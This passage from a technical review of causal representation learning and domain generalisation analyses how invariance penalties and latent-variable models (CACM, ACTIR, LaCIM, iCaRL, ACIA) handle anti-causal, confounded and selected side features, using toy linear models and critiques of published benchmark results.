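They also used MultiNLI, where writers add "not" to produce contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model made the same prediction for every input. The conditional constraint also makes more sense here because negation is partly a core feature. It allows predictions to vary with negation as much as the label does, whereas the marginal constraint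 allows no such variation.

### Tests on toys, digits and slabs

Kaur and colleagues ran an experiment on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, in which they varied only the constraint and kept the data and method the same. They made the lighting depend on the category, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95 in the training environments and no correlation in the test environment. Lighting is therefore an anti-causal side feature, and the representation should be independent of it given the label.

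| The penalty makes the representation independent of lighting, given | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 72.7% |
| the environment | 76.2% |
| the label | 79.7% |
| the label and the environment | 85.4% |

Adding the environment to the conditioning matters because each environment contains different toys, so the core feature varies between them. It made little difference on the coloured digits (70.4% with the environment and 69.7% without), where every environment draws on the same kinds of digit.

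Even the worst constraint beat ordinary training, which reached 65.5%. The small model helps explain this. On anti-causal data, suppose the penalty is λ times the squared covariance of f and A, which is the wrong, marginal constraint. As λ grows, C keeps its weight of 1/2, and only the weight on A changes:

weight on A = 1/2 − 2λ/(1 + 3λ)

At λ = 1, this weight is zero, and the predictor C/2 has an error of 1.25 in every column of the earlier table. This is worse than the 1.00 from the right constraint but much better than the 2.00 and 3.50 from ordinary training. A wrong constraint can therefore help somewhat if its strength is just right. Kaur and colleagues chose λ using validation data that resembled the test environment, which would make such a setting easier to find. When they varied λ on the toys, accuracy under a wrong constraint fell below 40% at the strongest setting, while accuracy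 under the right one barely changed.

On the coloured digits, CACM's 70.4% is close to the 75% that a perfect digit reader would get. C-MMD also enforces a conditional constraint but got only 29.4%, slightly below ordinary training's 30.9%. The difference is that CACM's penalty is based on colour and C-MMD's is based on the environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original version of the task, the link between colour and label differs by only ten percentage points between the two training environments, so an environment-based penalty would be small for a model that relies on colour. CACM also has the advantage of receiving the colour of every training image, which the other methods don't. IRM got 50.0% in this comparison but 66.9% in its inventors' experiments, so results also depend heavily on tuning.

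The constraint also has to suit the side feature it is applied to. With two side features on the toys, lighting (anti-causal) and camera angle (unrelated to the category), CACM reached 69.6%. CACM fell to 65.1% when Kaur and colleagues swapped the two features' roles in the algorithm's input.

These image experiments contain no confounded side features. Kaur and colleagues built three artificial datasets to study those. The core feature C is a number between 0 and 1. Its range is divided into slabs, which give the datasets their names, and the slab C falls in determines the class. The side feature has a simpler, linear relation to the class, so a network tends to learn it first.

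- In the anti-causal dataset, A equals the class in 90% to 100% of training cases and is usually off by one in the test.
- In the confounded dataset, a hidden coin raises the class by one in most training cases where it comes up heads, and it also determines A. In the test, it no longer affects the class.
- In the selected dataset, the selection rule changes between training and test, as described earlier.

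As the theory predicts, the conditional constraint did better on the anti-causal and selected datasets, and the marginal one did better on the confounded dataset. An earlier draft of the paper gives accuracies for two of these structures. On anti-causal data, the conditional constraint reached 94.1% and the marginal one 29.7%. On confounded data, the marginal constraint reached 62.4% and the conditional one 56.0%. The wrong constraint also does much more harm on anti-causal data in the small model. But the confounded test changes how the coin affects the class, as well as how often it comes up heads, so neither constraint could be expected to do well there.

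### What the right constraint leaves open

A predictor can satisfy the right constraint and still depend on the side feature Z. Veitch and colleagues stress that their independences are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. The independences describe distributions, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns each individual input. Checking the independences can also miss an effect of Z on the prediction if some values of Z never occur in training, or if an overlooked common cause affects both Z and the input.

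Even the right constraint can fail to rule out a shortcut. For the confounded coloured digits of Ahuja and colleagues, the marginal constraint is the right one, but it is also satisfied by a shortcut that follows the digit for one colour and contradicts it for the other. The shortcut's predictions are split evenly for either colour, so they are independent of colour. The shortcut is also more accurate in training than reading the digit, so training with this constraint would still lead the model to use it.

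Satisfying the constraint also doesn't guarantee good predictions elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor in a new environment, under certain conditions. Each label must be as common there as in training, and only the confounder or the selection rule may have changed. If the core feature causes the label and the side feature is confounded, the confounder must also have an additive effect:

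Y = g(C) + h(U) + noise

The small model meets this last condition, with e as the confounder. If instead Y = U · C, and U is 1 in one hospital and −1 in another, the label rises with C in the first and falls with C in the second. A perfect representation of C would then not help predict how the label varies with C in a third hospital. The confounded coloured digits also violate this condition.

Invariance can also throw away useful information. Suppose reviewers mention laughing only if a film is both good and a comedy. Such a remark would then prove, in any environment, that the film is good. A predictor invariant to genre can't use the remark, because changing the film's genre would remove it.

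The loss is worse in the earlier clinic with elderly patients, where a common cause U affects both the blood vessels (C = U + m) and the camera (A = U + n), and the diagnosis is Y = C + e. If the model can read the vessels exactly, ordinary training ignores the camera and has an error of 1.00. The conditional constraint raises the error to 1.07 and the marginal constraint raises it to 1.50, because both require the model to subtract some of A from C. Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that the penalties remove too much when the core and side features are correlated through a common cause.

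There is no need to choose a constraint if one can change the side feature directly. Wang and Veitch prove that a model finds the best invariant predictor under any of the three structures if training requires it to represent an input the same way for every possible value of the side feature. Cropping the metal token out of an X-ray or varying the brightness of a retina photograph approximates this. The full guarantee can't be achieved because nobody can list every irrelevant variation, and some changes also affect the label. For instance, recolouring a bird may turn it into a different species. Partial versions still often help, and they don't require knowing why the side feature predicts the label.

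### Keeping the unstable part and adapting it

All these methods discard the side feature, although it may be highly predictive in any one hospital. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, propose keeping it in a separate part of the model that can be refitted cheaply. Their method, ACTIR, is for problems in which the label causes the whole input. The prediction in environment E is

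f(X) = g(X) + M · h(X)

Here g is an invariant part, h captures the unstable features, and M is a matrix of weights that differs between environments. In a new environment, one can use g alone or refit the final linear layer on a few labelled examples.

Adding a correction makes sense because the scores are log-odds. If two features are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add, by Bayes' rule. In the version of the two-bit problem with equally common labels, a shape bit that is right 75% of the time contributes ±1.10, and a colour bit that is right 90% of the time contributes ±2.20. In an environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, the shape contribution is unchanged and the colour contribution changes sign. A model that adapts M would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone and 10% for a model that kept the old M.

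ACTIR needs no record of the side feature. It separates g from h by requiring them to be independent given the label, as the causal graph implies. Independence is hard to measure, so Jiang and Veitch penalise only the average of

g(X) · (h(X) − average of h among cases with the same label)

This is zero if g and h have no covariance within labels, though they can still be dependent in other ways. The training loss combines the error of g alone with the error of the adapted prediction. A gradient penalty similar to IRM's pushes each environment's M toward the best M for that environment.

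The method also assumes that the core part of the input doesn't affect the unstable part, as when changing the object in a photograph leaves the background unchanged. Even if this assumption holds, other pairs of g and h may satisfy the same condition, so training may not find the intended split.

A low penalty also can't confirm that the problem is anti-causal. In the confounded small model, where C causes the label, C and A fail the condition because they are dependent given Y. But a network that can mix its features can instead learn the pair C and A + C, which passes because the two have zero covariance given Y.

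## Latent-variable models that assume one structure

One can try to reconstruct how the data came about instead of constraining a representation. Researchers assume hidden factors behind the input and a causal graph connecting them to the label, then fit the whole model to the data. For a new input, the model infers the hidden factors and predicts the label using only those that the graph marks as causes of the label.

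These models usually build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder estimates the hidden factors from the input, and the decoder reconstructs the input from those estimates. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data. The bound rises when the reconstruction improves and when the estimates move closer to the prior, the distribution the factors are assumed to have.

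Nothing in a plain VAE makes it put the core feature in one factor and the side feature in another. That separation has to come from the independences implied by the assumed graph. If those independences are false, the model may put the features in the wrong factors.

### LaCIM: a common cause behind both blocks

*Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) divides the hidden factors into a block S that causes the label and a block Z that doesn't. Both blocks generate the input, and a hidden confounder U influences both. In the paper's example, the confounder is the time and weather in which people photograph animals. If someone mostly sees dogs on grass on sunny mornings and cats in snow on winter evenings, the scenery will predict the animal.

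The arrows are U → S, U → Z and S → Y, plus arrows from S and Z to the input. A new environment may change the distribution of U and its effect on the blocks, but not the way S determines the label or the way the blocks produce the input. Every path from Z to Y goes through S, so Y is independent of Z given S, and the joint distribution in environment e is

p(x, y, s, z) = p(x | s, z) · pₑ(s, z) · p(y | s)

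Only the middle factor differs between environments.

LaCIM uses "confounder" in a narrow sense. Its graph fits the earlier clinic example, where the patients' age affects both the blood vessels and the choice of camera but affects the diagnosis only through the vessels. The graph does not fit the confounded version of the small model, where A = e + n and e acts on the label directly, so A still provides information about Y once C is known.

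For each example, the training loss is

−log q(y | x) − average of [p(y | s) / q(y | x)] · log[p(x | s, z) · pₑ(s, z) / q(s, z | x)]

where q(s, z | x) is the encoder's guess, q(y | x) is the prediction that follows from it, and the average runs over guesses of s and z. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second rewards guesses that reconstruct the input and suit the prior, and it gives more weight to guesses whose s predicts the right label. Those weights contain s and not z, which is where the assumed independence enters the training.

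At test time, the environment is new and its prior is unknown, so Sun and colleagues search for the s and z that best reconstruct the input, then predict from s alone. (Their formula also adds the squared sizes of s and z with positive weights, which would reward large values, so they presumably meant to subtract them.) In the clinic with a noisy reading of the vessels, this procedure ignores the camera. Its error is at best 1.67, compared with 1.60 for ordinary training, but it can't get worse when the clinic buys a new camera.

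Sun and colleagues prove that the true S can be identified separately from Z, up to reordering and rescaling its components, and that the relation between S and the label can also be identified. The proof requires an invertible decoder, a confounder with a finite number of values, at least as many sufficiently different environments as the confounder has values, and data that follow the graph. For categorical labels, they prove only that some identifiable model comes arbitrarily close to the true distribution. This result is weaker because two models can produce nearly the same data from quite different hidden factors.

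In simulations with five separate environments, the correlation between recovered and true factors averaged 0.71 for one block and 0.84 for the other. When the researchers pooled the data, the averages were 0.41 and 0.71. The next table gives percentage accuracy on environments outside the training data. The cat and dog photographs come from 14 training environments, and the brain scans are grouped by the patient's age.

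| Method | Cats and dogs | Coloured digits | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.3 | 91.9 | 62.1 |
| IRM | 62.8 | 92.9 | 62.2 |
| The same VAE without separate blocks | 64.3 | 93.6 | 62.7 |
| LaCIM | 66.4 | 96.6 | 63.8 |

LaCIM performs best throughout, although its lead on the scans is about the size of the variation between runs. In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues made 120 images by pasting the animal from one photograph into the scene of another. LaCIM classified 55% of them correctly, and the other methods 49% to 50%. Guessing between two classes would give 50% on average, with a standard error of 4.6 points for 120 images, so LaCIM may have done no better than chance.

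In the coloured-digit dataset, the label determined the colour. Of the images with one label, 95% or 99% were green, compared with 5% or 1% of those with the other. Colour is therefore anti-causal, so the arrow in LaCIM's graph is wrong, yet LaCIM did well. It could do so because the digit alone determines the label, which makes colour and label independent given the digit, as the graph assumes.

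The independence also fails in Arjovsky and colleagues' version, with a quarter of the labels flipped. Sun and colleagues call that version out of scope because flipping makes the digit "correlated rather than causally related to the label". That reason seems wrong, since a digit still causes a label that someone then flips at random. The difference is that the colour now indicates which labels were flipped.

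### Can a common cause stand in for any spurious link?

One could defend LaCIM's graph by arguing that every spurious correlation amounts to a hidden common cause. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) start from a similar claim in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*. In their graph, a network extracts the features C and A from the input, C causes the label Y, and an undirected line joins A to Y. They concede that Y may cause A, as when someone colours digits according to their labels. But they state as a proposition, credited to a 1993 report by T. S. Verma, that the line represents a latent common cause, A ← L → Y.

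For A and Y alone, such an L always exists, because a variable that lists the possible outcomes can reproduce any joint distribution of the two, including one produced by the label causing the colour. In Qin and colleagues' example, L has four values, one for each combination of colour and label. L can describe the correlation, but it doesn't establish where the correlation came from. An undirected line normally means the direction is unknown, and a common cause is only one possibility.

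The substitution matters once the model includes C. If L is independent of C, the graph C → Y ← L → A makes C and A independent, and conditioning on Y makes them dependent. In the anti-causal version of the small model, C and A have a covariance of 1, which falls to 0 given Y. No choice of L can produce that pattern. Qin and colleagues' graph has a second path between the features, because the network extracts both from the same image. That path allows C and A to correlate, but it doesn't explain why the correlation would vanish given Y.

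The common cause also gets interventions wrong, since in the graph with L, changing the label would leave A where it was.

Qin and colleagues themselves go on to reject the common cause. Nothing in their graph confounds the effect of C on Y, so they infer that a trained model should work in new environments. But when they trained on digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, accuracy on unbiased images dropped sharply. They conclude that the correlation between A and Y must come from conditioning on a common effect of the two, which is the representation that the network learns.

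This inference is wrong, because a model can use other features even when the effect of the core feature is unconfounded. In the confounded small model, the effect of C on Y is also unconfounded, because C and e are independent. Ordinary training still gives A a weight of 1/2, because A helps to predict e, and the trained model fails when A changes.

Qin and colleagues' remedy weights each example by the inverse of the probability of its core feature given its side feature. It raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 72.3% to 73.4% for one base method and from 74.0% to 74.8% for another. They take this as further support for their graph. But if the digit determines the label, removing the correlation between digit and colour also removes the correlation between label and colour, whatever caused it.

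### LaCIM on the small model

Suppose we fit LaCIM's graph to data with an anti-causal side feature, A = Y + n, where the input determines C and A exactly. The graph requires the label to be independent of Z given S, and the input contains nothing beyond S and Z, so S must hold all the input's information about the label.

The best estimate of Y from the input is (C + A)/2, so that is what ends up in the "causal" block:

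S = (C + A)/2, Y = S + noise of variance 0.5

Z can hold whatever is left over, such as A itself. S and Z are then strongly correlated, but a confounder with enough values can account for this correlation. The model fits the distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and it learns the same predictor as ordinary training, which makes the same errors when A changes.

The confounded version leads to the same problem, with C + A/2 in the causal block. LaCIM can assign only the clinic's camera to the correct block.

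More generally, if the decoder is invertible and the prior can match the inputs in every environment, the input part of the likelihood is satisfied whatever S contains, leaving only the ordinary prediction loss on the pooled data. Any advantage over ordinary training must therefore come from restrictions on the prior or the networks, or from how the model infers s at test time.

### iCaRL: sorting causes from effects

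Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume less about the side feature. In their method, iCaRL, a hidden factor can be a cause of the label, an effect of it, or neither, and the factors can influence each other. The graph must have no loops, and it has to satisfy two independences:

- The input is independent of the label and the environment given all the hidden factors.
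- The label is independent of the environment given its causes.

A footnote adds the assumption that there are no unobserved confounders. A factor may correlate with the label through another hidden factor or through the environment, but not through something that can't be recovered from the input. This excludes the confounded small model, because e appears in the input only in combination with n.

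With v for the hidden factors, the model is

p(x, v | y, e) = p(x | v) · p(v | y, e)

Here e is the environment. Any joint distribution of the factors and the label can be written this way, so the formula doesn't specify which causes which. Lu and colleagues assume that p(v | y, e) is proportional to a base measure times exp[T(v) · λ(y, e)]. T contains fixed functions of each individual factor and the outputs of a neural network that takes all the factors as input. These outputs allow the factors to depend on each other given the label, as two causes of the same label do.

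**Training and prediction.** iCaRL works in three phases:

1. Train the VAE. Since the prior's normalising constant is unknown, a second loss fits the prior by matching the slopes of its log density to those of the encoder's guesses.
2. Test every pair of recovered factors for dependence, with and without conditioning on the label. Factors whose dependence increases given the label count as its causes.
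3. Train a predictor on these causes. For a new input, search for the factors that best reconstruct it, as LaCIM does.

Lu and colleagues prove that the first phase identifies the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if the decoder is injective and the labels and environments vary enough. This guarantee is fragile because the prior is so flexible. In the small model, C and A are jointly normal given Y, and so are C and C + A. A network can approximate the density of either pair as closely as desired over any bounded range, so a model with mixed factors can fit almost as well as the true one.

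The second phase uses a pair test, which relies on the claim that two factors become more dependent given the label only if both cause it. In the anti-causal small model, the correlation between C and A falls from 0.58 to 0 given the label, so the test correctly doesn't count A as a cause. But it also misses C, the only cause, because there is no second cause to pair it with. Lu and colleagues treat the case of a single cause separately and call it highly unlikely in practice.

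In the confounded version, the correlation goes from 0 to −0.58, so the test classifies A as a cause. The predictor becomes C + A/2, the same as in ordinary training. If the first phase had returned C and C + A instead, the correlation would have gone from 0.58 to 0. The test's result on the same data therefore depends on which representation of the input the VAE finds.

The claim can fail even when nothing is hidden. Let Y = C₁ + C₂ + e, where C₁, C₂ and all noise terms are independent with variance 1. Let A = C₂ + n, a side effect of C₂ that doesn't cause Y. Lu and colleagues allow such a factor. C₁ and A are uncorrelated, but their correlation given Y is −0.32, so the pair (C₁, A) passes the test, as does (C₁, C₂). A predictor built on (C₁, A) has a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for (C₁, C₂).

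In the main synthetic experiment, the label has one cause, C, and one effect, A. Lu and colleagues set the noise in the label to zero, so the label equals C, and A is useless to any model that can read C exactly. The noise in A has a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test environment. The table shows test mean squared errors.

| How C and A produce the input | Ordinary training | IRM | iCaRL |
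|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear mixture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Random neural network | 220.79 | 149.60 | 28.16 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise the last row, where iCaRL's error is far lower than its competitors'. A version with an ordinary VAE in the first phase had an error of 1,175, so the identifiable prior matters. However, the label has a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would score 1.00 in every row. iCaRL matches that score in the first two rows, but its error is 28 times as large in the third. It is more stable than its competitors when the mixture is nonlinear, but this experiment doesn't show that its predictions are usable.

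### If the factors must be independent given the label

iCaRL extends an earlier model, the identifiable VAE, whose prior makes the hidden factors independent of each other given the label and the environment. Lu and colleagues use this simpler prior themselves in the experiment above. It suits an anti-causal side feature, because C and A = Y + n really are independent given Y.

Suppose that someone applies it to the confounded version, A = e + n, with C and A as the two factors. Given Y, C has mean Y/2 and variance 1/2, and A has mean Y/2 and variance 3/2. The model gets both of these right. To predict Y, it combines them with the label's own distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2, as if C and A were independent pieces of evidence. The precisions (one over the variance) add up:

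1/2 + (1/2)² / (1/2) + (1/2)² / (3/2) = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 7/6

The reported variance is therefore 6/7, or 0.86, and the prediction is

(6/7) · (C + A/3) = 6C/7 + 2A/7

This prediction misses the label by C/7 + 5e/7 − 2n/7, which has variance 30/49, or 0.61. The best predictor, C + A/2, has an error variance of 0.50. The model is therefore less accurate than it could be, and less confident than it should be, because it doesn't account for how the errors in C and A partly cancel. Given Y, they tend to go in opposite directions.

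It is somewhat more robust than ordinary training because it gives A less weight. Its error is 1.18 when A becomes unrelated noise and 1.76 when the link changes sign, compared with 1.50 and 2.50 for ordinary training. But the error of a model that used only C would stay at 1.00 in both cases.

### ACIA: a graph for anti-causal data

A year before SaCRL, Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, proposed a method for anti-causal data called ACIA. Its graph is Y → X ← E, where X is the whole input, and the distribution factorises as

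P(X, Y, E) = P(X | Y, E) · P(Y) · P(E)

ACIA has no decoder and doesn't reconstruct the input. One network computes a low-level representation, which is supposed to keep the influence of both the label and the environment, and a second network distils a high-level representation from it. A classifier then predicts the label. The method minimises, for the worst training environment,

prediction loss + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

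R₁, a version of the conditional constraint, compares the average high-level representation between environments with the label held fixed. R₂ compares the expected label given the representation with the expected label under an intervention on the label.

The graph implies that the label is independent of the environment, so each label must be equally common in every environment. Given the label, the input as a whole still varies with the environment, as it does in SaCRL, which has the same graph. Behnam and Wang assert the opposite in the proof of their first theorem, where they treat the label Y as the only parent of the input X.

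The paper's toy example contradicts the proof, because when Y = 0, the probability that X = 1 is 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Some *part* of the input may well be independent of the environment given the label, and ACIA's high-level representation is meant to find such a part, but its existence is an additional assumption about the data.

The theorems concern convergence and error in new environments, and they don't show that the representation recovers the hidden factors. Under the main error bound, error in a new environment is no higher than in the worst training environment, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the labels are equally common in every environment. Otherwise, a model that misclassifies 10% of healthy patients and 40% of ill patients everywhere would have an error of 19% where 30% of patients are ill and 28% where 60% are.

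The R₁ penalty can miss colour because its formula averages over labels before it compares environments. In Behnam and Wang's coloured digits, 75% of even digits are red in the first environment and 25% in the second, and the reverse is true for odd digits, so about half of all digits are red in both environments. A representation that contained only colour would therefore have a penalty close to zero. A worked example later in the paper compares the averages separately for each label, which does detect the colour.

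ACIA reached 99.2% accuracy on the coloured digits and 99.1% on a version with rotated digits. The best of the ten other methods, VREx, reached 95.5% and 93.5%. The comparison omits ordinary training, which might also do well because the digit's shape nearly determines the label here.

On tissue images from Camelyon17, ACIA's accuracy is 84.4% in the results table but 87% in the text. The next best method scored 65.5%. A model that labels every image "normal" would score about 57% on the test hospitals' images, and six of the ten competitors scored lower than that. Two of the competitors, DANN and REx, have identical figures on all four measures. These baselines are too weak to support much of a comparison.

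Camelyon17 also barely tests either kind of side feature. Tumours appear in 40% to 44% of the images at each of the five hospitals, so the hospital hardly predicts the label. The dataset tests whether a model works on images with unfamiliar stains. Behnam and Wang leave confounded and mixed structures to future work.

**ACIA's penalty on confounded data.** The penalty could go wrong on confounded data, as the small model shows. Let A = e + n, and suppose the second hospital labels more liberally, so that e has mean 1 there instead of 0. For a given label, C then averages 1/2 lower in the second hospital, and A averages 1/2 higher. Even the label-by-label version of R₁ is therefore zero only if C and A get equal weights.

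The penalty therefore selects C + A, which equals Y + n, the anti-causal side feature. With the best scale for the first hospital, the predictor is 2(C + A)/3. Its error is 0.67 in training, 2.00 when A becomes unrelated noise and 3.33 when A's link changes sign. Ordinary training does better in the last two cases, with errors of 1.50 and 2.50. If the second hospital had instead only calibrated its scanner differently, adding 1 to A, the penalty would have removed A and kept C. The features ACIA selects therefore depend on which mechanism the environment changes.

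### When a wrong model fits well

The table compares what each graph or prior requires with the three linear examples. For iCaRL, the comparison assumes that the label has a second, independent cause to pair with C. In the clinic, that second cause is independent of the camera until we condition on Y, so the pair test wrongly classifies the camera as a cause.

| Model | What it requires | Anti-causal, A = Y + n | Confounded, A = e + n | Clinic, where U acts on Y only through C |
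|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCIM | Y independent of A given C | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Identifiable VAE | C independent of A given Y | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| iCaRL | Only causes become more dependent given Y | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| ACIA | Representation independent of E given Y | Depends on what E changes | Depends on what E changes | Depends on what E changes |

A model that "fails" rarely fits the data badly, because its hidden factors are whatever makes it fit, and an invertible decoder allows many possible factors. The identifiable VAE had an error of 0.61 on confounded data because its factors were fixed as C and A. If the factors are learned instead, they can be C and C + A, which are independent given Y. The model then fits perfectly, with an error of 0.50, but it describes a confounded side feature as an anti-causal one.

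If something does fix the factors, such as cropping the metal token out of an X-ray to measure A, the identifiable VAE implies a covariance of 1/2 between C and A, but the covariance in the data is 0. The variance it assigns to its predictions is also 0.86, while their actual error is 0.61. Either sign of a bad fit would reveal that the assumed independence is false.

Data from several environments can also expose a wrong graph, but only if the environments differ in a way the graph rules out. LaCIM requires the relation between S and the label to be the same in every environment. In the anti-causal version, if e has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another, the best predictor is (C + A)/2 in the first and (C + 4A)/5 in the second, so no shared relation fits both. With equal amounts of data from each hospital, the best single linear predictor is 2C/7 + 5A/7. Its errors are 0.59 and 0.84,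 compared with 0.50 and 0.80 for separate predictors.

Those gaps are small, and someone who looked only at the pooled error would miss them. If the hospitals differ only in the distribution of C, there is no gap, because (C + A)/2 is the best predictor in both. LaCIM then fits every hospital perfectly with the side feature in its causal block. A good fit across hospitals is evidence that the relation between S and the label is stable under the changes that occurred among them, but not that S contains only causes of the label or that the relation will survive a change in how A arises.

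## What can be recovered when a hidden common cause is present

A latent-variable model can fit its data perfectly while placing the side feature in its causal block, as LaCIM does on the small model. Research on causal representation learning looks for conditions under which every model that fits the data must contain the same latent variables, so that this can't happen. Most of its theorems assume that no unmeasured common cause acts on those variables, which rules out many confounded side features. A few recent results relax this assumption. Other methods aim to estimate a causal effect or build a good predictor without recovering the latent variables.

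### Degrees of recovery

Data can't reveal the names or units of latent variables, so the theorems promise recovery only up to a stated ambiguity. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define the two most common kinds. In component-wise recovery, each learned variable is an invertible function of a single true one:

learned variable j = ψⱼ(true variable π(j))

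Here π is a reordering. If each ψⱼ can only multiply by a constant, the variables are recovered "up to order and scale". Block recovery recovers groups of variables, up to the order of the groups and any invertible transformation within each group.

Recovering variables separately, rather than only in blocks, matters a great deal for a side feature. If a method returns −2C in one slot and A³ in another, someone who can tell which is which can drop A³ and lose nothing. If C and A belong to the same block, the method may return C and C + A. Adding C to A is what turned a confounded side feature into an anti-causal one, so block recovery doesn't make the confounded and anti-causal accounts any easier to tell apart.

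In a third, intermediate kind of recovery, a learned variable may contain the true variable and certain of its direct causes, but nothing else.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Suppose an image depends on two independent latent variables, Z₁ and Z₂, each normal with variance 1. Then (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 are also independent and normal with variance 1. The function that turns latent variables into pixels is unknown, and some function produces the same images from the second pair, so both pairs explain the images equally well. The same is true of other distributions if the function can be nonlinear, because one can transform each variable to be normal, combine the two as above, and then reverse the transformations.

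Data from a second environment can distinguish Z₁ and Z₂ from the rotated variables. If the variance of Z₁ rises to 4 there, Z₁ and Z₂ remain independent, but the rotated variables have a covariance of 1.5. Interventions, paired views of the same scene, and auxiliary variables such as a label or a time stamp can serve the same purpose. Ni mentions one result that uses observations from before and after an unknown intervention, and another that uses recordings over time with known intervention targets.

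Methods that use extra data of this kind usually also restrict the latent variables. In the standard model, as Li and colleagues write it, each latent variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. Assuming this independence means assuming there are no hidden confounders, because a common cause missing from the model would enter the noise of both its effects and make the two noise terms dependent.

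The earlier clinic shows what happens if the assumption is wrong. The patients' age U affects the blood vessels (C = U + m) and the choice of camera (A = U + n). A model with independent noise terms has to explain the covariance of C and A with an arrow between them, and

A = C/2 + noise of variance 3/2

does so perfectly. According to this model, raising C by one unit would raise A by half a unit. In fact it would leave A unchanged, since damaged vessels don't make a clinic buy a different camera.

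Counting U as another latent variable avoids the problem, but most theorems also require that the image determine every latent variable. This may hold for age in a photograph of the retina, but not for a hospital's habit of labelling liberally, which isn't visible in a chest X-ray.

### An intervention that separates the two structures

In the earlier two-channel scan, the first channel shows C and the second shows S = C + e + n. In the anti-causal account, the second channel is the side feature, so A = S. In the confounded account, the second channel shows a mark printed over the lungs, so A = S − C. Both accounts fit the data, whatever the distributions of C, e and n.

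Suppose a second hospital sets the side feature to a random number m, unrelated to the patient, and changes nothing else. This is a hard intervention, which cuts a variable off from all its causes. If the anti-causal account is true, the second channel becomes m, but if the confounded account is true, it becomes C + m, because the lungs still show through the mark.

| Second channel in the second hospital | Anti-causal account, A = S | Confounded account, A = S − C |
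|---|---|---|
| m | A = m, an ordinary intervention | A = m − C, so A has gained C as a cause |
| C + m | A = C + m, so A has gained C as a direct cause | A = m, an ordinary intervention |

Each account can still describe either row, but for one of them it needs an arrow from C to A that isn't in its graph. An intervention can cut or change the arrows into a variable but can't create new ones. So if we assume that the second hospital intervened only on A, we can use the data to choose between the accounts.

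For linear models, no third description avoids this. Suppose that the second channel becomes m, and let the core feature be the mixture αC + βS. An intervention on A can't change the core feature's covariance with the label. That covariance is α + 2β in the first hospital and α in the second, so β must be 0 and the core feature is C. After the intervention, A must be independent of C, so A must be S, up to scale. But C and S have a covariance of 1 in the first hospital, which is impossible if A is a confounded side feature of the form e + n.

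The change must also affect how A depends on its causes. As before, a change in the amount of noise alone is not evidence for either account.

If the assumption is false, the method can give the wrong answer with no sign of error. Suppose the side feature is a confounded mark, and the second hospital's software sets its brightness to m − C to keep it legible over the lungs. The second channel then shows m, as if someone had intervened on a chest tube. A method based on the assumption of an ordinary intervention would identify the side feature as anti-causal, and its model would fit the data from both hospitals perfectly. The same happens if the second hospital prints its mark in place of the lungs instead of over them, because this changes the function from latent variables to pixels, and nearly all these theorems require that function to stay fixed.

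Hospitals seldom differ in only one respect. The ones that Zech and colleagues studied differed in their patients, their image processing and how liberally they labelled. The assumption that only one thing differs is more believable in a laboratory, where the experimenter chooses what to change.

### A theorem for environments that change in many ways

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, drop the requirement that environments change one mechanism at a time. Earlier results for an arbitrary smooth mixing function often relied on knowing which environments came from interventions on the same latent variable. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, this is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to renaming. Their theorem doesn't require this knowledge. It also allows soft changes,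 which change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence.

In the main version, each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise, with no hidden common causes. The functions and the noise may vary between environments, but the graph and the mixing function may not. The proof finds the direction of the arrows from the curvature of the logarithm of the latent variables' joint density. If a variable z has no effects of its own, it enters the log density only through

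−(z − f(its causes))² / (2σ²)

The second derivative of this term with respect to z is −1/σ², a constant, so differentiating again gives zero. A variable that has effects also appears inside their functions, and if those functions are curved, the third derivatives generally aren't zero. Third derivatives of zero therefore identify a variable at the end of the causal order. Its causes are the variables that still depend on it when all the others are held fixed. The procedure then sets this variable aside and repeats with the rest.

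The theorem recovers the whole graph, and each latent variable up to mixing with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes of that variable that are also direct causes of all its effects. In the anti-causal graph C → Y → A, with Y counted among the latent variables, C and Y are recovered separately. A may be mixed with Y, because A has no effects and so the condition holds trivially. In the confounded graph C → Y ← e → A, with e counted as a fourth latent variable, A may be mixed with e, and Y with both C and e. C is recovered without mixing in both graphs, which is what someone building a predictor needs most.

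The price is the number of environments, which has to be at least

3n + 3 · (number of links) + (number of triangles) − 2 · (number of variables without effects) + 1

where n is the number of latent variables. The links connect variables that stay dependent when all the others are held fixed. By this formula, the anti-causal graph needs 14 environments. The confounded graph needs 22, because C and e also count as linked through their common effect Y. Zech and colleagues had three hospital systems. The environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, which nobody can check without seeing the latent variables.

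The theorem does not cover the small model, because when every function is linear, all the third derivatives are zero and every variable looks as if it had no effects. Ni describes a 2026 result by Liu and colleagues that does cover linear models with normal noise. The result requires causal coefficients that vary enough with an observed context, and a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish. For the side feature, that condition would be a hospital where the label has no effect on A, much like the hard intervention above.

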